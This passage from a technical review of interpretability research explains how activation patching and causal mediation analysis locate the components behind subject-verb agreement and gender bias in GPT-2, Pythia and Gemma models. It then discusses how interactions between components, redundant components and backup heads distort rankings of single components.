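Masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it, provide a harder test. Mueller and colleagues gave them sentences such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it", with a mask token in place of the verb. The model predicts the verb at the mask's position, which is never the subject's position, even when the two are next to each other. If the position of the prediction were the whole explanation, we would expect a masked model to have a single profile shape, as XLNet does.

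Mueller and colleagues tested masked models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, as well as multilingual BERT and the left-to-right model XGLM. In each language, they found two profiles of effect across layers, one for simple subject-verb agreement and another for sentences in which a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb.

This result suggests that position alone does not explain the two shapes. Position explains why both profiles must end at zero in a masked model, but below the top layer it only allows them to differ, without explaining why they would. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that a head that always attends to the previous word can pass on the grammatical number of an adjacent subject, while a more distant subject requires a head that can locate it. If these heads were in different layers, the profiles would differ, and the model would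 in that sense have two mechanisms.

Mueller and colleagues did test whether the profile for adjacent words merely reflects familiar word pairs. They repeated the procedure with pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects. In both multilingual BERT and XGLM, the neurons for these pairs had almost no overlap with the neurons for agreement. The agreement structures, by contrast, shared many of their top neurons with one another, including across the divide between adjacent and separated sentences. (Two random sets of 30 neurons from multilingual BERT would have at least one in common only about 9% of the time.)

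At least some of the components the model uses for adjacent agreement are therefore shared, and the model does not process it as just another common word pair. But the researchers leave open whether there are two mechanisms or one whose output the model uses differently depending on the sentence.

### Patching the word before the verb

Patching the other end of the path as well would separate the explanations more directly. In a sentence such as "The kids gently admire", this means measuring the effects at "gently" as well as at "kids". The neurons that matter at "gently" in the upper layers should be largely the same as those that matter there at the subject in sentences where the verb directly follows it if GPT-2 has one mechanism, and largely different if it has two. A rise in the whole-vector effect at "gently" would not separate the explanations, because that effect has to reach the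 total effect at the top layer under either one.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched whole vectors at every position and layer in Gemma 2B, one of Google's open models, using sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Patching the subject in the early layers strongly shifted the prediction towards the verb form that matches the patched-in grammatical number. The attention block of layer 13, which has four layers above it, then carried the number to the last position. Gemma 2B thus behaves much like the invented model in which the number leaves the subject's position mostly in layer 3.

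A single head in layer 13 had the largest effect, followed by one in layer 17. The MLP blocks at the last position, especially the one in layer 13, then turned the subject's number into a preference for a verb form. In the middle layers, some information about the number also appeared at the words in between, such as "that" and the verb of the relative clause. So when an effect disappears from the subject, it may not have reached the last position yet. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar patterns in two other Gemma models, each with one key attention head.

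### The same circuit in adjacent and separated sentences

The most detailed account of this path comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from different stages of training. In pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, they reduced the path to one attention head and 18 neurons. (These neurons are hidden units inside MLP blocks, unlike the coordinates in the GPT-2 studies.)

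The head is in layer 13, counting from 0. Ten of the neurons are at the subject in layers below the head, and the other eight are at the last position in layers above it. This matches the four-layer example, where the subject matters before the transfer and the last position matters after it.

The researchers measured how sufficient and how necessary this circuit is. For sufficiency, they replaced its values with those from the sentence with the other subject number, then divided the resulting change by the change from swapping the subject itself. This amounts to an indirect effect as a share of the total effect, on a logarithmic scale. For necessity, they replaced the circuit's values with averages and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared.

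For sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", the model's preference for the correct verb form is 3.48 in log probability, and swapping the subject changes it to −3.48. Copying the circuit's values changes it to −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96 = 83%. Its necessity is 78%.

The circuit also works in sentences without a distractor between subject and verb, where it is 78% sufficient and 67% necessary. Yao and colleagues searched for it only in sentences with a prepositional phrase, so this is evidence that pythia-1b uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of sentence. If the subject is the last word, the model does not have to move information about its number to another position, which may be why the circuit is less necessary there.

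This may not apply directly to GPT-2. The test without a distractor used only 32 sentence pairs, and values copied from these sentences had only a weak effect in other structures. The circuit also failed in sentences with an appended adverb. In GPT-2, sentences with an adverb had the same profile shape as those with a prepositional phrase, so a similar profile may not mean the model uses the same components.

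Yao and colleagues also tracked the circuit through training and found that the layer where the transfer happens can change even though the architecture doesn't. In pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number early on. The head in layer 13 later became the most important, although the model had already learned agreement within the first 2% of training. They repeated the analysis on ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m with different random seeds. A small set of late-layer heads usually carried the number, but the most important heads differed between runs, and in every run the top three changed between the early and final versions of the model.

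## Attention heads in the lower-middle layers, and why another study found later ones

In Pythia, the attention heads that carry a subject's grammatical number are in the upper layers. For gender bias in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found the most influential heads in lower layers, between a quarter and just under half of the way up the model. They tested the heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and used a different kind of sentence for the neurons.

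### Two people and a pronoun

The sentences come from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets from 2018 that test for gender bias in linking pronouns to nouns, a task known as coreference resolution. A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the possible continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The first makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and the second if "she" is the farmer. The output measure is again the odds of the anti-stereotypical option:

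y = p(was screaming) / p(was caring)

The *swap-gender* change to the prompt replaces "she" with "he". A model that follows the stereotype should then link the pronoun to the farmer, which raises y.

Vig and colleagues used 290 sentences from Winobias, which pairs occupations with opposite stereotypes, and 44 from Winogender, which pairs an occupation with another participant. They had no gender statistics for the participants, so they assumed each participant had the opposite gender stereotype to the occupation.

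The total effects are far smaller than for the Professions prompts. On Winobias they average 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 112 and 225 on Professions. Vig and colleagues suggest that the bias in the Professions prompts comes more directly from the representations of single words. The effects on Winobias and Winogender also correlate only weakly with official statistics on the occupations' gender balance (0.17 to 0.26, depending on the model).

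Even the 0.25 is an average over a filtered set. The researchers dropped all examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of the 160 sentences in the main Winobias set for GPT-2 small. Without the filter, the average is 0.115. The untrained model has a total effect of 0.07 on Winobias, but if the researchers filtered its examples the same way, some of that effect is an artefact, because the filter keeps only positive values.

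### Patching where a head attends

For each head, Vig and colleagues ran the "she" prompt with that head's attention weights from the "he" prompt. The pronoun is the last word and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the weights at the pronoun differ between the two runs. For example, the swap might raise a head's weight on "farmer" from 0.2 to 0.6. A head that always attends to the previous word has an effect of zero, because its weights do not depend on the pronoun.

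Copying only the attention weights loses little in these sentences. The content at the earlier words is identical in both runs, so any change in what the head brings from them comes from the weights. Copying the weights misses only the difference in content at the pronoun itself.

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Patching all the heads in a layer together also produced the largest effects in the middle layers, and the untrained model did not show this pattern. Vig and colleagues used greedy selection to find how many heads are enough to match the effect of patching all 144, adding at each step the remaining head that most increased the joint effect.

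Suppose heads P, Q and R have effects of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04 on their own. P and Q do the same thing, so their combined effect is only 0.11, while P and R together reach 0.14. To choose two heads, top-k selection would take P and Q, and greedy selection would take P and R. Greedy selection needs 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 patched runs per prompt to choose ten heads, compared with about 150 for top-k. A complete greedy ranking of the 9,984 neurons would take about 50 million runs per prompt.

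Ten heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and the first six the procedure chose were all in layers 4 and 5. If the procedure had chosen heads at random, the chance of the first six all being in two neighbouring layers would have been about 1 in 7,600.

Greedy selection does not always find the smallest set. If adding a head never lowered the effect, and any given head added less to a larger set, greedy selection would be guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the effect of the best set of the same size. Neither condition strictly holds here, and many heads reduce the effect. A set of fewer than ten heads might therefore also work.

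All the attention heads together account for only part of the total effect, because the word "he" can make "was caring" less likely without any link to a noun. Still, the heads' joint indirect effect is larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the distilled one.

The share of heads needed on Winobias is similar across model sizes: 6% in the distilled model, 7% in small, 8% in medium and 6% in large. The number of heads rises from about 4 in the distilled model to about 43 in large. On Winogender, 4% to 5% of heads are enough.

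### The strongest heads and their relative depth

Vig and colleagues plotted the attention of the three strongest heads in each model for the sentence about the nurse and the farmer. The first number in a head's name is its layer. The "stereotypical noun" in the table is the one whose stereotype matches the pronoun, which is the nurse for "she" and the farmer for "he".

| Model | Layers | Head | Attends mainly to | Relative depth |
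|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6 | 3-1 | stereotypical noun | 0.50 |
| | | 2-6 | other noun | 0.33 |
| | | 3-6 | spread roughly evenly | 0.50 |
| Small | 12 | 5-10 | stereotypical noun | 0.42 |
| | | 5-8 | words after the stereotypical noun | 0.42 |
| | | 4-6 | other noun | 0.33 |
| Medium | 24 | 10-12 | stereotypical noun | 0.42 |
| | | 10-9 | words after the stereotypical noun | 0.42 |
| | | 6-15 | words after the stereotypical noun | 0.25 |
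| Large | 36 | 16-5 | stereotypical noun, sometimes the next word | 0.44 |
| | | 15-6 | stereotypical noun, sometimes the next word | 0.42 |
| | | 16-19 | words after the other noun | 0.44 |
| XL | 48 | 16-5 | word after the stereotypical noun | 0.33 |
| | | 17-10 | word after the stereotypical noun | 0.35 |
| | | 16-24 | words after the other noun | 0.33 |

In the four full-size models, these heads are at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.44, which is what "lower-middle" means here. If the layer numbering starts at 0, as it does in much transformer software, each head is one layer later and the range becomes 0.29 to 0.50. The heads are not at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. GPT-2 XL has 12 more layers than GPT-2 large, but its strongest heads are in layers 16 and 17, compared with 15 and 16 in GPT-2 large.

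The attention patterns are consistent with these heads linking the pronoun to a person. Jesse Vig had already identified head 5-10 as a coreference head in 2019 by looking at its attention. In GPT-2 small, the three heads behaved roughly the same way on the ten Winobias sentences with the largest total effects.

### Why the link forms partway up

A head can link a pronoun to a noun only after the model has processed the noun far enough for the head to find it. A head in the first layer might already be able to match "nurse" with "she", because the stereotype is probably available in the embedding. But many of the heads in the table attend to the words *after* a noun, such as "examined", which has no gender of its own. Attending to "examined" helps only if an earlier head has already moved information about the nurse there, which takes at least one layer.

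The model also needs layers above the link to make use of it, because the output measure does not depend on the pronoun's position alone. Vig and colleagues score a continuation of several words by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If "was caring" and "was screaming" are two tokens each, the probability of "was" cancels:

y = √(p(was) × p(screaming | was)) / √(p(was) × p(caring | was)) = √(p(screaming | was) / p(caring | was))

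The model predicts "caring" or "screaming" from the position of "was", one word after the pronoun. The effect of patching at the pronoun must therefore be zero in the top layer, as it is when a subject is separated from its verb. The same is true for every pair of continuations that begin with the same word.

The square root also makes the effects look smaller. In a pair like this one, a total effect of 0.25 means the odds of "screaming" against "caring" rose by 56%, since 1.25² ≈ 1.56.

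These limits rule out only the two ends of the model. They do not explain why the strongest heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 4 and 5 rather than, say, layers 7 and 8. Their position must be a result of training.

### Later heads in the same model

Chintam and colleagues also looked for the heads behind gender bias in GPT-2 small, but used Professions prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They replaced the profession with "man" or "woman" and patched each head's *output* at the last position, where the model predicts the pronoun. They compared three search methods.

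The first method, causal mediation analysis as in the original study, selected the ten heads with the largest indirect effects. The second, ACDC (automated circuit discovery), tested the connections between components one by one. It removed a connection if cutting it changed the difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns by less than 0.01.

The third method, which the researchers developed themselves and call DiffMask+, learns a number m between 0 and 1 for each of the 144 heads and blends the outputs from the two prompts accordingly:

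blended output = (1 − m) × output on the original prompt + m × output on the changed prompt

Training adjusts all 144 numbers together to make the anti-stereotypical pronoun as likely as possible. Two penalties keep the number of selected heads near ten and the model's other predictions close to what they were. Because the training is joint, the method can account for redundant heads with much less computation than greedy selection.

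All three methods selected heads mostly in the later layers, mainly the last four of the twelve. They shared five of their top ten heads. Mediation analysis and ACDC agreed with each other more than with DiffMask+, which chose four heads that neither of the others did. Chintam and colleagues think this may be because only DiffMask+ penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

The agreement between the three methods is evidence that finding late heads doesn't depend on one search algorithm. The prompts and the patched position were the same for all three, so either could still have influenced the result.

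### Weights, outputs and positions

Chintam and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the datasets, because Winobias and Winogender test coreference and the Professions prompts do not. The task is a reason to expect later heads in their study. After "The nurse said that", the model predicts the pronoun from the last position, which is also where the researchers patched. A head in the very last layer can therefore change the odds directly, which it cannot do in the sentence about the nurse and the farmer.

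The two studies also differ in what they patched. Suppose the gender of the noun reaches the end of "The nurse said that" in two steps. Head A in layer 4 copies it from "nurse" to "said", and head B in layer 10 copies it from "said" to "that". Each head always attends to the same position, and the gender has no other route to "that". The table gives each head's indirect effect as a share of the total effect.

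| What the researcher patches | Head A (layer 4) | Head B (layer 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, at every position | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs, at the last position only | 0 | 1.0 |
| Outputs, at every position | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Patching the attention weights reveals neither head, because neither changes where it attends. Patching outputs at the last position reveals only head B, although the behaviour depends equally on both heads. Chintam and colleagues wanted to know which heads bring gender bias into the last position, so patching outputs there makes sense. But this method favours heads at the end of the route, which tend to be in later layers.

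The output of a late head also contains the results of computation in earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026), which proposes patching a model's parameters instead of its internal values, describes activation patching as a way to find where signals become causally effective, including places that merely route or collect them. Head B is one of these places, because it has the full effect but plays no part in associating nurses with women.

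This fits the researchers' hypothesis that the late heads transfer gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence. The researchers cite earlier work in which MLP blocks in the lower layers enrich the representation of a noun, and attention heads in later layers then extract information from it. On this account, the early-layer neurons and the late heads carry out two stages of the same process.

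The effects of single neurons at the noun drop sharply after the first layer, so the late heads may pick up the gender from a word such as "said" rather than from the noun itself. Patching the whole vector at each position would test this.

Patching outputs would have a different drawback on the Winobias prompts. The pronoun is the word that changes, and the heads of interest operate at that same position. Even a first-layer head that attends only to the pronoun would give a different output for "she" and "he", so early heads could rank highly simply because they process the new word.

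### The changed word

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, lists four choices in a patching experiment: the original input, the changed input, the internal site and the output measure. The changed input should remove the relevant information and change as little else as possible. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, goes further and states that the changed prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments replace either the correct answer's symbol or its content.

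*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) made the first systematic comparison of such choices. One of its tests used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they changed the second "John", but almost all the variants of their method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

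The results differ because the two changes trace different information. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which of the two people is the right answer, and the strongest effects come mainly from heads that tell the name movers where to attend. Those heads must be in lower layers than the name movers, because a head can only influence heads in higher layers. Replacing the first two names with others changes what the name movers copy, so that experiment finds heads in later layers.

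In the gender studies, changing "she" to "he" tests which person the model selects, while changing "nurse" to "man" tests what the model copies from the one person in the sentence. Even with identical patching methods, the second experiment would probably show a larger role for heads near the output.

Zhang and Nanda also compared adding random noise to a word's embedding with replacing the word. They tested both in GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, patching the MLP blocks five layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16 of 48. With a replaced word, the peak was weaker by a factor of two to five, depending on how many layers they patched together.

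Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in training. In the sentences about John and Mary, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58 without noise. With noise on the second "John", the weight on "Mary" fell to 0.26, and "John" received 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words instead of adding noise where possible, although they do not claim that the results from noise are false. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. Both gender studies replaced words, so noise cannot explain why their results differ.

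### The output measure

The choice of output measure can also change where an effect appears to be. In the experiment on facts, Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in the middle of it. When they replaced words, the total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens, measured by the probability of the right answer. The ratio was only 1.22 when measured by the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. When they used noise instead, the two ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

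Measuring effects by probability can also miss negative heads, which work against the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 3%. Raising its score by 1, with all other scores unchanged, increases that probability by 4.8 percentage points, but lowering the score by 1 decreases it by only 1.9 points, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda missed one known negative head for this reason when they used probability, but found it when they used the logit difference.

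The odds in the gender studies are closely related to the logit difference:

log(p(he) / p(she)) = score(he) − score(she)

Proportional changes in the odds are not symmetric. Raising the log-odds of the anti-stereotypical answer by 1 multiplies its odds by 2.72, an effect of +1.72, while lowering them by 1 gives an effect of −0.63. Ranking heads by the average change in the odds therefore favours those that push towards the anti-stereotypical answer.

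Vig and colleagues tried three other measures and found that the heads' effects were less sparse in absolute terms but followed the same relative pattern. All four measures use the probabilities of the same two continuations, however, so comparing them tests only the scale, not which words to compare. Chintam and colleagues also found similar heads whether they used ACDC's probability difference or the odds. The scale is therefore unlikely to be the main reason one study found heads in the middle layers and the other found them in late layers.

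### How stable such rankings are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much indirect effects vary from one input to another. They computed exact effects for the connections between components of GPT-2 small, one input at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

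They then looked at circuits, the sets of connections that a search method selects as important. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they redrew the dataset at random from the same examples, the average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

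Technical settings also mattered. In one test on a Llama model, changing how the method averages over examples and which replacement values it uses produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. The difference in size explains part of this, as one circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, but they shared only three.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, although the task was the same. Wu et al. also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks and in a small Pythia model, and concluded that a single circuit for a whole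 task may not exist.

This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues, who found an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing their prompts. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit. If two datasets contain a similar mixture of sentence types, their averages may lead to similar circuits even when each sentence type uses different connections.

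The strongest heads in the study by Vig and colleagues overlapped significantly between Winobias and Winogender, and between the filtered and unfiltered versions. The sentences in both datasets contain two people and end in a pronoun. The Professions templates are also uniform, each with one person followed by a verb and "that" or "because". Given the results of Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 small may well use different heads for the two types of sentence. Testing this would require ranking the heads on both types with the same patching method, which neither gender study did.

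## Interactions between components and what a ranking by single effects misses

When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, the effects added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The gap was much smaller for attention heads. On the Winobias sentences, the sum of the heads' single effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3% in any GPT-2 model.

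Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of gender bias, while neurons combine "synergistically". Part of this contrast comes from the scale on which they measured the effects.

### Effects that multiply

Suppose 100 neurons each raise the odds of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by 5%, whatever the other neurons do. Their single effects of 0.05 add up to 5. Patching all of them multiplies the odds by 1.05^100, or about 131.5, so the joint effect is about 130.5. That is about 26 times the sum, even though no neuron's effect on the odds depends on the others.

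Independent effects of this kind add up in log-odds, where each neuron contributes ln(1.05) ≈ 0.049. Because ln(1 + x) is close to x for small effects, the sum of the single effects is already close to a sum in log-odds. It should therefore be compared with ln(1 + joint effect), which for GPT-2 small is ln(113.3) ≈ 4.7.

The first two columns of numbers in the table come from Vig and colleagues, and the other two are derived from those columns. The last column shows what the joint effect would be if the single effects multiplied.

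| Model | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) | Joint effect if single effects multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 | about 900 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 | 54 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 32 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 | 7 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 | 17 |

In GPT-2 small, the joint effect is 28 times the sum of the single effects on the original scale but 1.2 times the sum on the log scale. The log-scale match is looser for the other sizes, with ratios of 1.4 in medium, 1.9 in XL and 2.2 in large. In the distilled model, the sum exceeds the joint effect.

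The conversion is approximate because the joint effects are averages over prompts, and the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. If the odds rose 10-fold for one prompt and 217-fold for another, the logarithm of the average factor would be 4.73, but the average logarithm would be 3.84. The values in the fourth column are therefore too high. In GPT-2 small, accounting for the difference between the two stereotype groups lowers 4.7 to about 4.6, and accounting for differences within the groups would lower it further. This correction improves the match in GPT-2 small and worsens it in the distilled model.

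The sum also counts the same information several times, because the 768 embedding neurons together already produce the full joint effect. If neurons contributed independently in log-odds, the single effects of these 768 would add up to the full effect, and the neurons in each later layer would add more. The sum over all 13 layers should then be well above the logarithm of the joint effect, but in GPT-2 small it is slightly below. The close match is probably partly a coincidence, and even in log-odds, neurons have some joint effect beyond the sum of their single effects.

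For the heads, it hardly matters whether effects are added or multiplied, because each effect is small. Ten heads that each multiply the odds by 1.02 have a joint effect of 0.219, compared with a sum of 0.20, and this 9% difference is within the range that Vig and colleagues found. A sum that matches the joint effect is only weak evidence that heads are independent, because overlapping pairs and reinforcing pairs can cancel out in the total.

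### Patching in both directions

To find out whether a neuron depends on the others, a researcher can measure its indirect effect and then patch in the other direction, by running the "man" prompt with the neuron's value from the "nurse" prompt. The part of the change that disappears is the total indirect effect, and the interaction is the difference between the two effects. With y(A, B) again standing for the output on prompt A with the neuron's value from prompt B, and with effects measured as plain differences:

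interaction = [y(man, man) − y(man, nurse)] − [y(nurse, man) − y(nurse, nurse)]

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the indirect effect. If the neuron's contribution is the same whatever the rest of the network is doing, the two are equal and the interaction is zero.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined this quantity in transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They call the indirect effect "pure" and use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, whereas Pearl and Vig and colleagues used "natural indirect effect" for the indirect effect.

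They also call a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour *clean* and the altered version *corrupted*. *Denoising* copies a clean value into a corrupted run and measures the indirect effect, while *noising* copies a corrupted value into a clean run and measures the total indirect effect. Noising is now the more common way to rank components, so many recent rankings measure a different quantity from the GPT-2 gender study.

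Interactions can arise anywhere in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every component. Patching a head changes what that head adds to the stream but leaves everything else in the stream as it was. Later layers then process the two together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

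The two changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted values of the component and of the rest. The curvature measures how far the later layers depart from linearity in the region between the runs. In a simple example, the output is m × b, where m is the component and b is the rest. If m goes from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 3, changing either alone has no effect, but changing both gives 6. The interaction is therefore 6, which equals the limit of 2 × 3 × 1, since the curvature here is 1.

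A component and its surroundings interact only if both change and the later layers respond nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value of six heads in GPT-2 small from clean to corrupted, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value.

An interaction measured in odds may also come entirely from the choice of measure. For example, a neuron might multiply the odds by 1.05 in any context. On the nurse prompt, it would raise them from 0.14 to 0.147, an indirect effect of 0.05. On the man prompt, restoring the neuron's old value would lower the odds from 13.1 to 12.5. Dividing that change by the same starting odds of 0.14 gives a total indirect effect of about 4.5. In log-odds, both effects are 0.049 and the interaction is zero.

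### Redundant parts and parts that need each other

Two invented models show which components each measure misses. Each has heads P and Q and scores 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The first model scores 1 if at least one head has its clean value, and the second scores 1 only if both do.

| Model | Indirect effect of P or Q | Total indirect effect of P or Q | Interaction | Effect of changing both heads |
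|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

In the first model, copying P's clean value into the corrupted run fully restores the score, but removing P from the clean run does not lower the score because Q still works. A ranking by total indirect effect would therefore miss both heads. In the second model, restoring P alone does not raise the score because Q is still corrupted, so a ranking by indirect effect would miss both heads.

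Adding up the single effects does not give the joint effect either, which is 1 in all cases. In the first model, the two indirect effects add up to 2 and the two total indirect effects to 0. In the second model, the indirect effects add up to 0 and the total indirect effects to 2.

Vig and colleagues ranked neurons and heads by their indirect effects. Their rankings should therefore include redundant components but could omit those that work only in combination.

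### How far the two rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both measures and compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement and 0.603 for gender bias.

They also tested *indirect object identification*, the task with the sentences about John and Mary. When the corrupted prompt used the same names in swapped roles, the correlation was 0.919. When it used unrelated names with none repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The two rankings agreed less when the corrupted prompt differed more from the clean one, as the limit on the interaction would suggest.

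Vig and colleagues found that the two measures are nearly equal for heads on Winobias. They fitted a line to the values for every head and sentence, and it had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the close match to the small edit, which only replaces "she" with "he".

The correlation of 0.603 does not contradict this. Heads with large effects dominate a fitted line, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to the many heads whose effects are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. Also, one team patched attention weights and the other patched head outputs. Even on Winobias, the line explained only 78% of the variance, so the measures can differ for a particular head and sentence.

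The differences can become large, as in the names task. Other researchers had already identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task and worked out their roles, so their findings provide an independent check. The table lists five of these heads, with effects measured as changes in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0, and the ranks are out of 144.

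| Head | Role | Indirect effect (rank) | Total indirect effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | steers other heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
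| L3H0 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |

L9H9 resembles the redundant heads in the first invented model. Adding its clean output to a corrupted run helps more than adding any other head's, but removing it from a clean run does little harm. Removing L9H6 from a clean run even makes the right answer more likely on average. L8H6, L5H5 and L3H0 resemble the heads that depend on each other. They supply information that the name-copying heads use, but that information has little effect when the name-copying heads are still working from the corrupted prompt.

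The choice of measure also changes which layers appear to contain the important heads. The top five heads by indirect effect are all in layers 9 and 10, while the top five by total indirect effect are in layers 3 to 8. Neither list is wrong, but someone who saw only one would miss the layers identified by the other.

The ranking also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. L5H5 has a large total indirect effect because the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, which removes the repetition that L5H5 helps to detect. If the names were only swapped, one name would still be repeated, and L5H5 would fall out of the top 26 by either measure.

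### When removing more costs less

Groups of heads can interact as strongly as single heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the corrupted prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads produced the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result.

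The effect of removing the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. If it is, removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they contribute to the right answer. Removing them after the circuit has already been removed raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so without the circuit they push the output towards the wrong name. The first effect minus the second, −2.52, is the interaction between the two groups of heads.

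Redundancy also occurs among early-layer MLP blocks. In another test on GPT-2 small, the prompt gives the year an event began and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model has to complete the second year with a later one. Removing the MLP block in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 obtained by adding the two separate effects. Each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their importance.

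Benchmarks with a known right answer may not reveal this problem. Some consist of small transformers that a compiler builds from a program, so researchers know what each part does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found virtually no interaction in 99 of them, because the compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. A ranking method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained model.

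### Backup heads

Compensation can also come from components that are inactive until another one fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred word.

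Disabling one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. In one example, attention layer 20 compensated for layer 18. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less when an attention layer that raised that score was disabled. Together, the two effects restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers.

McGrath and colleagues found such backups in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused the backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes damage components by accident, which would make robustness useful.

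Neither patching measure detects a backup that is completely inactive in normal operation. Suppose head P writes the right name, and head Q writes it only if P fails. On the clean prompt Q writes nothing, so copying its clean output into another run or removing it has no effect. A head with no role at all would also score zero on both measures. Researchers can detect Q's importance only if they remove P first.

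Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that no score based only on single components in the intact model can always tell an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They illustrate this with the names task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name-copying heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

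The method measures the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then after the three main heads have been removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect increases. The ranking's score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The method scored 0.94, while ranking heads by the effect of removing them from the intact model scored 0.60. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed first, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the model is damaged.

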